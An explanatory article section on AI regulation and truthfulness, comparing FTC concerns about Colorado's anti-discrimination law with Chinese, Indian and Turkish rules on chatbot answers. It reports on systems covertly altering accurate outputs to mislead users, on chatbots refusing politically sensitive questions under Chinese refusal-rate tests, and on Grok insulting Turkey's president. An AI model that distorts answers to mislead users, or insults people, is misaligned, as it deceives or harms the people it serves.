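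### Colorado's law against discrimination

The FTC's main example of a state law that could cause hidden steering is Colorado's original AI law, which gave companies broad duties to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. Companies had to avoid outputs that could leave a protected group worse off, even if nobody intended this. The FTC fears that companies would alter accurate outputs to avoid being sued. It recognises no exception for companies that mislead users in order to comply with a state law.

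Defenders of Colorado's law reject the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems. Moriarty adds that the original law required protection against discrimination and did not expressly require companies to build in an ideology.

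Either side can be right, depending on what the system is supposed to predict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 people in each group could do it well. Managers have hired all the capable men but only 40 of the capable women. A tool that copied the managers perfectly would recommend 60 men and 40 women. It would accurately predict whom managers hire, but it would reject 20 women who could do the job. Recommending those women too would make the tool more accurate about ability.

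Suppose instead that only 40 of the women could do the job, and the tool identified them correctly. Forcing it to recommend equal numbers would add 20 women who couldn't do the job. The FTC worries about this kind of distortion. An employer whose only data are the managers' past decisions can't tell the two cases apart, so it needs another source of evidence about who can do the work.

Colorado changed its law before the FTC published its proposal. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the original version, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. A federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. In May, the legislature replaced it with a law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law has rules on disclosure and consumer rights, and Moriarty explains that its standard for bias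 is existing state and federal civil rights law. According to PPC Land, the FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" the law but thinks it still raises many of the same concerns.

The FTC argues that federal law overrides a state law that requires companies to deceive their customers. Moriarty considers this a weak argument against Colorado, because a company could obey both governments by adjusting its system and telling users it had done so. No court has yet ruled on the FTC's theory.

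### Accuracy and socialist values in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, explicitly require providers to uphold the government's political values, which they call "core socialist values". They also forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages its image. Providers must also take effective measures to make answers more accurate and reliable, and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data.

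An earlier draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version requires effective measures instead, and it exempts research systems not offered to the public. Supporters can defend it as protection against fraud, false information and discrimination, all of which it covers. Many governments want such protection, and few would object to more accurate answers.

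The two demands conflict when an accurate answer embarrasses the state. For example, a truthful account of how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would damage the government's image. A chatbot can avoid the conflict by refusing to answer, but Chinese regulators also limit refusals. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers test a model on one set of questions that it should refuse and another that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system.

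The same standard applies the government's values to sources. Developers must sample each source of training text before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. Content that violates core socialist values counts towards the 5%. A source could therefore be rejected for its politics even if every statement in it were true.

China's rules are much more restrictive than the American ones. A company in the United States can still offer the public a chatbot that criticises the president, and it can challenge the government in court and in the press. But both the order on federal purchases and the Chinese measures call for objectivity while letting the government identify political ideas that a model should promote or avoid.

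### Answers about leaders in India and Turkey

In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts called fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior technology minister, said the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google said it had acted to fix the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political subjects.

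Gemini's reply accurately reported what Modi's critics had said. Whether they were right is harder to judge and depends on both the evidence and the definition of fascism. Modi's supporters had a fairer complaint about consistency, since Gemini had reportedly answered the same question about other leaders more cautiously.

India's technology ministry responded in March with an advisory telling companies to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to the public. Defenders of the advisory could point out that a national election was weeks away. Critics objected that start-ups couldn't work under such a rule. Requiring permission would also have given the government power over systems that people might use to judge it. The ministry withdrew the requirement two weeks later and asked for warning labels instead.

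In July 2025, an Ankara court blocked access in Turkey to some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors also opened an investigation. Insulting the president is punishable in Turkey by up to four years in prison. A supporter of the court's order could argue that a company's chatbot shouldn't have more freedom than a citizen.

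The Turkish dispute was over vulgar insults, which usually make no factual claims, but it could indirectly harm factual answers. Turkish authorities have used the same law against journalists and political opponents, so a developer that wanted to avoid further blocks might train its chatbot to avoid accurate criticism as well as abuse.

These governments have very different politics, but each claims some authority over what a chatbot may present as true, fair or acceptable. Their disagreements show that this authority is politically contested, but they don't show that the truth varies by country. A picture of George Washington as a Black man is inaccurate in every country. If an Indian court had ruled Gemini's answer illegal, it would still be true that Modi's critics had made the accusation Gemini reported.
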